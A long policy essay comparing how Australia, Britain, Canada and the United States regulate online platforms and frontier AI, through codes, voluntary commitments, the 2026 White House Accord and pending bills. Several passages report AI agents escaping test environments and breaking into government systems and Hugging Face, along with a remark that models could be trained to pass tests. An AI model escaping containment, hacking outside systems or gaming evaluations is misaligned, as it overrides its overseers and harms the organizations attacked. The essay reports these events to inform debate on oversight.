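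In the draft, the duty of care begins a year after the bill becomes law, which would be around the end of 2027. The draft also removes the provisions for making industry codes and standards from the Act on that day. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* describes a transitional year in which the government will fold the existing codes and standards into the duty. If the final Act keeps to that timetable, most of the second-round codes will last about 21 months, after taking 20 months to make.

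### Looking inside the systems

In November 2026, marking ten years as eSafety Commissioner, Inman Grant argued that regulators need the technical skill and legal power to examine platforms and AI systems for themselves. She said a company's policies and assurances aren't enough to establish whether its safeguards work, so regulators have to see the underlying systems, processes and outcomes, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

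The Commissioner has an obvious interest in larger powers, but the record of self-assessment under Responsible Care and of self-reported data in Victoria's energy market supports her argument. She had also spent years questioning companies and fining those that answered late or badly, and a regulator that relies on such answers learns mostly what companies choose to tell it.

The new law only partly meets her demand. Sworn evidence makes lying riskier, and documents can reveal what a company's engineers knew. Sock puppet accounts let her test a service without the company's knowledge, which is better than reading its policy. But these accounts show only a system's outputs, and the draft allows her to generate material with AI only where making or possessing it isn't a crime. She could not use one to check whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, which is what she would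 most like to know. A regulator of frontier AI would have a similar problem testing whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. It would need explicit legal authority to run dangerous tests, a secure place to run them, and staff who could understand the results.

### Free speech, cost and vagueness

The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* had objected to the draft's weak safeguards for journalism and to the communications minister's power to add new kinds of harmful material to both lists. The minister must first consider the Commissioner's advice, and Parliament can normally disallow additions, but this is still a broad power for a politician to hold over lawful speech.

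The American ambassador, David Brat, said that defining harms vaguely and imposing fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech. This is the best argument against the law, because a company loses almost nothing by removing a lawful post but might face a huge fine for leaving up an unlawful one. The government's communications department acknowledged, in material summarized by the Office of Impact Analysis, that services might moderate more strictly than intended, and proposed to address this through guidance.

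eSafety rejected the warning about free speech, on the ground that internet companies rely on engagement to make money, as iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reports. That is a good reason to doubt that platforms will purge popular material. It is less reassuring about unpopular opinions, which bring in little revenue and may not be worth any legal risk.

The most disputed part of the draft classed material that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as harmful to children. Parliament amended the definition, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the law was not about disagreeing with feminism or expressing an opinion. Senator Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, still complained of "undefined concepts of harm". A critic at UTS (2026) objected instead that the draft was too narrow, because it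 covered harmful content and conduct but probably not risks to elections, media freedom or freedom of expression, which European law addresses.

Vagueness is also a problem for the regulator. "Appropriate" has the same weakness as "true and fair" in company accounts, because an AI company could easily find an eminent expert to say that its action qualified. The standard that the Commissioner wrote for apps and websites requires a high-risk generative AI service to look for abuse images in its training data. A court can decide quite quickly whether the service did so, but could take years to decide whether it took appropriate action.

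The communications department estimates that the changes will cost Australian businesses an average of A$1.408 million a year over ten years. That would pay for perhaps ten compliance staff in the entire economy, which seems too low for annual risk assessments across so many services. The estimate also covers only Australian businesses, while Brat's complaint was about the burden on American companies. Wells has said that low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website, won't be covered. For the largest companies, which already have similar duties in Britain and the European Union, the extra cost is probably modest compared with the possible fines.

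Taylor's promise to repeal the duty may matter more in the short run than any of these arguments. If the duty begins around the end of 2027, it will have applied for a year at most before an election that could lead to its repeal. A company that expects the opposition to win has a good reason to delay expensive design changes.

### Did co-regulation fail?

The Commissioner asked for 17 codes across the two rounds. She found all of them inadequate when she first ruled on a full set of drafts, but eventually accepted 15 and replaced the other two with standards. Without a backstop, Australia would presumably have ended up with something like the drafts she rejected. Instead it got enforceable rules on AI companions, a subject hardly anyone had been thinking about when Parliament created the procedure.

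The case against co-regulation is mostly about time and scope. Putting both sets of rules in place took from mid-2021 until March 2026, and they still barely covered how platforms are designed. The narrow scope was partly Parliament's choice, because it wrote the code provisions mainly around kinds of content. Parliament could have called for industry codes about algorithms instead, but each change in the technology would still have required another long negotiation.

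It's hard to say how much of the industry's cooperation in the second round came from the threat of standards. The government had announced in November 2024 that it intended to legislate a duty of care, months before the associations submitted their drafts. Companies may have strengthened the codes to influence that law, or because they expected to need the same safeguards anyway. The announcement also departed from tit-for-tat, because the industry eventually cooperated and still got tougher regulation. Other industries may conclude that a good code benefits them less than they had hoped.

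Companies will still write much of their own regulation under the new duty, in the form of risk assessments. Industry associations will no longer negotiate a code for a whole section of the industry and send it to the Commissioner for approval. Because each company will answer for itself, the firm that bargains hardest will no longer be able to keep the rules weak for everyone. The change also removes a useful check, because the Commissioner could reject a weak code before it took effect but will see a weak risk assessment only if she asks for it.

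The codes should be most useful as evidence of what companies can do. A court deciding what action was appropriate for a chatbot that talks to children can look at what the industry agreed to in 2025. A company that has checked its users' ages since March 2026 will find it hard to argue two years later that age checks are impractical.

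## Promised AI laws in Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada relied on promised laws, whereas Australia's Parliament gave its regulator the power to impose rules before the industry had drafted any. The British and Canadian governments both obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in late 2023. Canada already had a bill before Parliament that was meant to replace its voluntary commitments with binding rules, and a new British government promised a law the following year. Neither country has passed its promised law.

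### The agreement at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and set up the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed there that governments should help test new models before and after release. They faced little threat of legislation. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said days earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate. A few months later his government accepted that AI would eventually need binding rules, but warned that rules made too soon could quickly go out of date.

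By May 2024 the House of Commons science committee had found that AISI was unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, because it regarded refusal as a breach of the summit agreement. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, described this in comments published by WiredGov as "an agreement that developers would submit new models".

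The companies could dispute this reading. The government had announced collaboration on testing without specifying how early a company must hand over a model, how long the tests should last, or which models counted. But the announcement clearly included testing before release, so a company that refused this altogether was hardly keeping its word. The committee left it to the next government to name developers, so no particular developer had to defend itself. Publicity would have been a mild sanction, and the government had nothing stronger.

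### A law without a date

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won a majority of more than 150 seats, so it could have passed such a law fairly easily. This made the threat effective in Halfteck's terms, and companies only had to judge whether it was credible.

At first ministers seemed serious about legislating. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that they agreed with the science committee that AI needed its own legislation, and promised to consult "shortly" and give AISI a statutory basis. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would come within a year. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the bill, which officials were then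 drafting, as an attempt to both protect public safety and support growth.

In February 2025, British newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay close to the new Trump administration. A month later, a junior minister, Feryal Clark, still told Parliament that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, she replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). By January 2026, her successor, Kanishka Narayan, was answering a question about safeguards by pointing to existing laws and AISI's work (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

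Later that year, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into government systems, ministers and officials took a firmer tone. In September a government spokesperson said nobody should assume that the existing framework would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). On 12 October Narayan went further, saying in a speech, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). But a few days earlier, Breese had reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

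On 6 December, nearly 30 months after the manifesto, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new frontier AI law and said that independent testing before release should not be legally required. He argued that no single country could pass such a law on its own, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*.

The developer from the earlier example shows how much a threat can weaken in that time. Suppose that in mid-2024 it saw a 60 percent chance that Britain would impose the $400 million standard in two years. It would have spent up to about $198 million a year on voluntary measures to avoid this. If it now sees a 10 percent chance of the same standard in three years, it would spend at most $30 million. Ministers can weaken a threat this way just by repeatedly postponing a promised law, even if they never abandon it.

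### What AISI gets by asking

AISI has obtained a lot by agreement. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, it has more than 100 technical specialists, and a minister told Parliament in May 2026 that it had engaged with every frontier company before deployment, including with Anthropic over its Mythos model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

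However, the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or that it will act if AISI considers a model more dangerous than the company does. The committee found ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment and insufficient controls on models that a company uses internally before release. Controls on internal use matter because a model can escape or cause damage before its developer releases it.

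In September 2026 AISI lost some of its access when Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which was available only to a set of American organizations. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A US official said this was "because they're American companies". On 22 September the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and reports suggested that AISI would not get these either (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*).

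The US government then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) credited talks with the companies and the US government for ending the interruption, and said AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI had not seen a model before its launch on 22 September, access was restored too late for a pre-release test.

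The table compares AISI's access with the prospects for a British law.

| Period | How likely a law looked | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Unlikely soon | Companies agreed to testing in principle, but some did not provide models |
| Late 2024 | Likely | AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
| Early 2025 to May 2026 | Less and less likely | By May 2026, according to a minister, AISI had engaged with all frontier companies |
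| September and October 2026 | Uncertain | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1; access resumed after talks with Washington |

Companies seem to have given AISI more access as the bill became less likely, which suggests that fear of a British law was not their main reason for cooperating. Cooperation also brought them free testing by specialists and a good relationship with a government. The threat of a law may still have helped in late 2024, but AISI carried out both of its tests from that period jointly with its American counterpart, so it is hard to separate the effect of British pressure from that of American pressure.

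Access is also a limited measure of how companies behave. "Engaged with" could mean a thorough test or a few meetings. Even a thorough test doesn't show that a company delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard because of what AISI found.

### Powers through a cybersecurity bill

On 19 October 2026 the UK government sought some legal powers over AI by proposing an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The amendment was meant to help ministers find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

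Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalize it for refusing. Smith fairly objects that ministers introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little chance to examine it.

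Even on Smith's reading, the clause would be narrower than the law Labour promised. It would apply to developers through their links to essential services, so it would be better suited to a model that could disrupt a power station than to one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Until ministers write the secondary legislation, companies can't know what they would have to do.

### Canada's voluntary code

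Canada proposed an AI law before it had a code. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, C-27. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, with fines for the worst offenses of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the government had to propose amendments to cover general-purpose systems.

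In September 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI that would apply until the Act took effect. Signatories promised to assess foreseeable harms, test their systems against deliberate attacks, and monitor them after release. Developers of publicly available systems also promised to publish a description of their training data and provide a way to detect AI-generated content. The code had no penalties, and no regulator checked whether companies followed it.

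The first signatories included Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of large language models, and the telecoms company Telus, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Tobi Lütke, the head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, publicly refused to support the code and said the country needed builders more than referees. Refusing had no legal consequences for him or anyone else.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was suspended until March. The suspension ended every government bill that had not passed, including C-27, which a House of Commons committee was still examining after two and a half years. The AI Act therefore lapsed without Parliament voting it down. The voluntary code remained in place, but there was no longer a bill pending to follow it.

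The code required no regular public reports that would let outsiders check whether signatories became less careful after the bill lapsed in January 2025. Cohere published a safety framework the following month, so the end of the bill did not stop all voluntary work. But Cohere had promised that framework at an international summit in Seoul, which makes it weak evidence about the effect of Canadian law in either direction.

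Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in 2025 that the country would put less emphasis on regulation. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies behind AI chatbots, according to Ridder (2026) in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada told Ridder that the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on the details. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that the government also introduced a new AI strategy and a long-awaited privacy bill.

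These proposals address separately the issues that C-27 tried to cover in one bill. They seem better suited to protecting chatbot users and personal data than to testing frontier models for severe risks. In September 2026 Solomon promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*) at the same annual conference in Montreal where Champagne had launched the voluntary code three years earlier.

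Canada's threat was more credible than Britain's in one way, because companies could read the bill and see the fines. But the Liberals had no majority in the House of Commons and could not be sure of passing it. British ministers had the votes to pass a frontier AI bill but never introduced one.

### Were there good reasons to wait?

Governments in both countries worried that strict rules would discourage investment. This concern is more serious in Canada, where a law could burden a domestic developer such as Cohere. Labour's promise covered only a handful of companies, nearly all of them foreign-owned, so most British businesses would have had nothing to comply with. Growth also depends on people's willingness to use AI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that they won't use it if they don't trust it. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a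 speaker cited the view of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

Reynolds mainly feared that Britain would lose access to the best models if it passed a law. According to Constantin, officials also worry that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models. The risk is real, because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States and a company could delay a release there without much harm to its business, but it may be smaller than ministers think. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union. The difference is only four percentage points, even though the EU has binding rules for frontier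 developers and Britain does not. These figures are not conclusive, because a compulsory test before every release might cause longer delays than the EU's rules do.

Staying close to Washington did not protect Britain's access either. AISI lost it in September 2026, even though Britain had no law that might have provoked the companies or the White House. Negotiation restored it quickly, and might have been harder if Britain had been threatening American firms with fines. But a legal duty would have given those firms a reason to refuse the White House's request, or at least to ask for an exception. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

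The fear of outdated rules is a good argument against putting detailed tests into an act of Parliament. Canada's AI Act, for example, was still a bill when ChatGPT made it outdated. But that fear is a much weaker argument against letting a regulator write and update rules. Australia's Commissioner imposed duties on generative AI under a law passed before ChatGPT existed. Waiting is also risky, because a government that starts work only after a disaster will still need time to pass a law, find staff and consult.

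A government that has concluded that a law would do more harm than good should say so, because each missed deadline makes its next threat to legislate less believable. Reynolds was at least clear, but by explaining that Britain would not legislate for fear of losing the models, he also told developers that they could threaten to withhold them if a later government tries to pass a law.

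## US federal commitments, from 2023 to the 2026 White House Accord

American AI companies made their first large set of safety promises in Washington in July 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit. Congress had passed no law to enforce them, and it has passed none to enforce the promises six companies made at the White House in September 2026. The federal government can still act against AI companies using powers that Congress created for other purposes. In 2026 it used such powers to label Anthropic a risk to military supply chains and, in effect, to force the company to switch off two models.

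### Eight promises to the White House

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

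1. test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognize AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and can't do;
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
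8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so it required little of a company that stayed behind the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Nobody monitored compliance, and the commitments carried no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business claims, might have treated a broken promise as deception, but this would have been slow and uncertain. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order with some binding requirements. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025 but left the voluntary commitments in place.

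### The Seoul frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that only four companies had published one by September 2024, and another 13 had committed to do so.

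The deadline had some effect, as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 released frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. But only 12 developers in total had published one by September 2026, so at least five of the 13 seem to have missed the deadline by more than a year and a half. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline either.

### Grading the companies

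*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. It turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

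The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

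A company may have scored low because it published little. Seven of the eight promises did not require it to publish anything, and a detailed account of its security could help a thief. Some high scores are too generous, because companies with no audio or image models got full marks for labeling the output of such models. The study also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies described what their models can do, for example, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues sensibly suggest that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done differently because of it.

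*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much companies had promised in twelve Seoul frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

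The frameworks' wording matters more than their scores, because many use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Almost any decision would comply with a promise worded this way, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept it.

### Promises that got weaker

Companies can also rewrite promises they no longer want to keep. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of roughly 300 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When companies published an account of a revision, they did not clearly identify 64 percent of the significant changes. They were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them.

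| Developer | What changed | What the developer told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It had set a danger threshold for AI that speeds up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It removed the figure and the dates | It had "sharpened" its capability levels |
| OpenAI | A commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access became a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | None of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this |
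| Anthropic | In its largest revision, in 2026, it weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26 | It explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had bound it regardless of what rivals did, but left many individual changes out |
| xAI | It revised its framework four times, and the two largest revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened | It published no account of any revision |

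Anthropic has loosened its unilateral commitments, which is a significant loss because a company that takes a burdensome precaution only if its rivals do may never take it.

Zhu's 75 percent excludes 173 new commitments. If they are included, just under half of all changes were weakenings. Some of those may have been sensible corrections to rules that had proved unworkable, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. He classified the changes with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, and no second person checked them independently. But the examples are easy to verify. It is much harder to test whether research is "substantially" faster than "historical rates" than whether its speed has doubled.

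### First step or race to the bottom

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, makes a good case for starting with voluntary commitments. Lawmakers find it hard to write rules for poorly understood dangers, and it is safer to require a practice that companies have already tried. In aviation, for example, airlines adopted safety practices through their associations before regulators made them law. Voluntary commitments can also have legal consequences without a new statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most developers take becomes harder for the others to skip.

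He argues against relying on promises because competition weakens them. If one developer skips a month of testing, it reaches customers first, and the others have a reason to copy it even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Google, for instance, pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the pledge in 2025, citing competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise argues that one lab's weaker standards give the rest a market incentive to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, which makes it easier to follow a competitor in lowering standards.

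Zhu's results fit this argument but don't prove it, because companies might also loosen promises that were too expensive or badly drafted from the start. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence. A promise that binds a company whatever its rivals do puts it at the greatest disadvantage when they have promised nothing similar, so competition should weaken that kind of promise sooner than a promise to publish a report.

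The two arguments are compatible. Wildeford expects voluntary commitments to need binding rules eventually, and he doubts that AI will have the decades that aviation had. Some companies now agree. Microsoft, one of the first seven signatories of the 2023 commitments, calls in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. A company that is willing to test thoroughly is at less of a disadvantage if the law makes its competitors do the same.

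### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

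The accord followed a run of accidents in which models under test broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic alone reported four such cases, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

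The companies agreed to four layers of control but at first set no dates. In December, they agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company agreed to have | What it must do, and by when |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
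| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor who assesses the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Companies face no sanction for missing these dates. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord. Asked which agencies would respond to misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which is the best placed to act on a broken promise. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might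 eventually make sense. But Trump opposes federal legislation, so companies have little reason to fear it while he is president.

Lawsuits are a more immediate risk. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A plaintiff could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does, but only after someone had been harmed. The companies would probably argue that a voluntary document sets no legal standard.

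Even so, the accord makes one important improvement on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outsider to check each company's controls. It also asks for internal audit, on which seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

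The audits may be of little use, however. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes for another contract next year is not the disinterested outsider that King and Lenox had in mind. The company also wrote the standards it will be judged against, and the audit has no deadline. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so a damning report might never reach the public or the government. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, because otherwise those who do the work properly will lose business to those who don't.

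### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that could give the accord a backstop. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
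|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revised version) | The least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards | Members introduced the original in the House in July |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need a license, in the form of government approval, before releasing an advanced model | New in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

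The original FRONTIER Act had Republican and Democratic sponsors. It would have required independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was also meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

A company that carried out the accord in good faith would already be doing some of what the July bill required, which might make such a law easier to pass but also less of a threat. A licensing law is a stronger threat because a developer that was refused a license could lose an entire product, but this also gives developers a much stronger reason to lobby against it.

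All three bills are a long way from becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier set of House proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". If Congress passed one of the bills, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Every unfinished bill will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to start again. That will happen before anyone can see whether the companies have met the accord's second deadline.

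Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028, and delay weakens a threat. The accord has not stopped members of Congress from asking for more. The two strongest bills appeared two months after the signing, even though early self-regulation leaves legislators with less to gain from a law.

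### Export controls, testing and purchasing

The government showed in June 2026 that it could halt a model's use without a new law. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect required the company to disable both models for customers everywhere, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026). Amazon had reportedly told officials how a user could get around the safeguards.

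Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements in May in which companies let CAISI, the federal AI testing center, evaluate models before and after release. In August the administration added a broader review, under which developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, but it decided not to publish the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that even the terms "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" had no clear definition, and that the review seemed to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

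This review is formally voluntary, but after June a developer can't be sure what will happen if it refuses. The policy analyst Adam Thierer called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize it. Fear of another shutdown may well give developers a stronger reason to cooperate than the accord does. But export controls have the weakness that Ayres and Braithwaite saw in any single drastic power. Officials might use them again if a model's safeguards failed badly, but they would be very unlikely to shut down a model used around the world over a minor breach, such as hiring an auditor three weeks late.

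Secrecy weakens the threat further. A company can change its conduct to avoid a sanction only if it knows what conduct will trigger one. Unpublished criteria also make it hard for the public to tell a safety decision from a political favor. Officials have a reason to keep some tests classified, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them, but that doesn't justify hiding which models the review covers or what happens when one fails.

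Federal purchasing could provide the missing intermediate sanctions. The government could refuse new contracts to a company without an auditor, then end existing contracts if it still did not appoint one. The government already uses its buying power to influence how companies build models. Under an order that Trump signed in July 2025, federal agencies may not use AI models with "ideological biases", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A similar condition requiring a safety auditor would be easier to check than a model's neutrality. It would have less effect on a developer that sells mainly to consumers and private businesses.

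### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's most controversial use of its buying power was an attempt to remove safeguards. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work. The National (2026) observed that the White House had not hesitated to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic, despite its commitment to deregulation.

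Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

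Arguably, the dispute makes federal safety threats more believable. Companies can no longer assume that Washington would never seriously hurt one of its leading AI developers, particularly during a race with China. The government carried out its threat, and an appeals court has so far allowed it. Developers that sell to the military also know that officials can harm them quickly, without waiting for Congress.

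But for a threat to work, companies also have to know how to avoid the punishment. Anthropic got into trouble for insisting on limits to how the military used its model, so a rival could reasonably conclude that it is safest to promise less and give officials what they want. The appeals court added to the problem by accepting a developer's ability to influence its models as grounds for suspicion, since developers need that ability to correct dangerous behavior. Companies may also tell the government less about their models' weaknesses if they think officials could use the information against them in an unrelated dispute.

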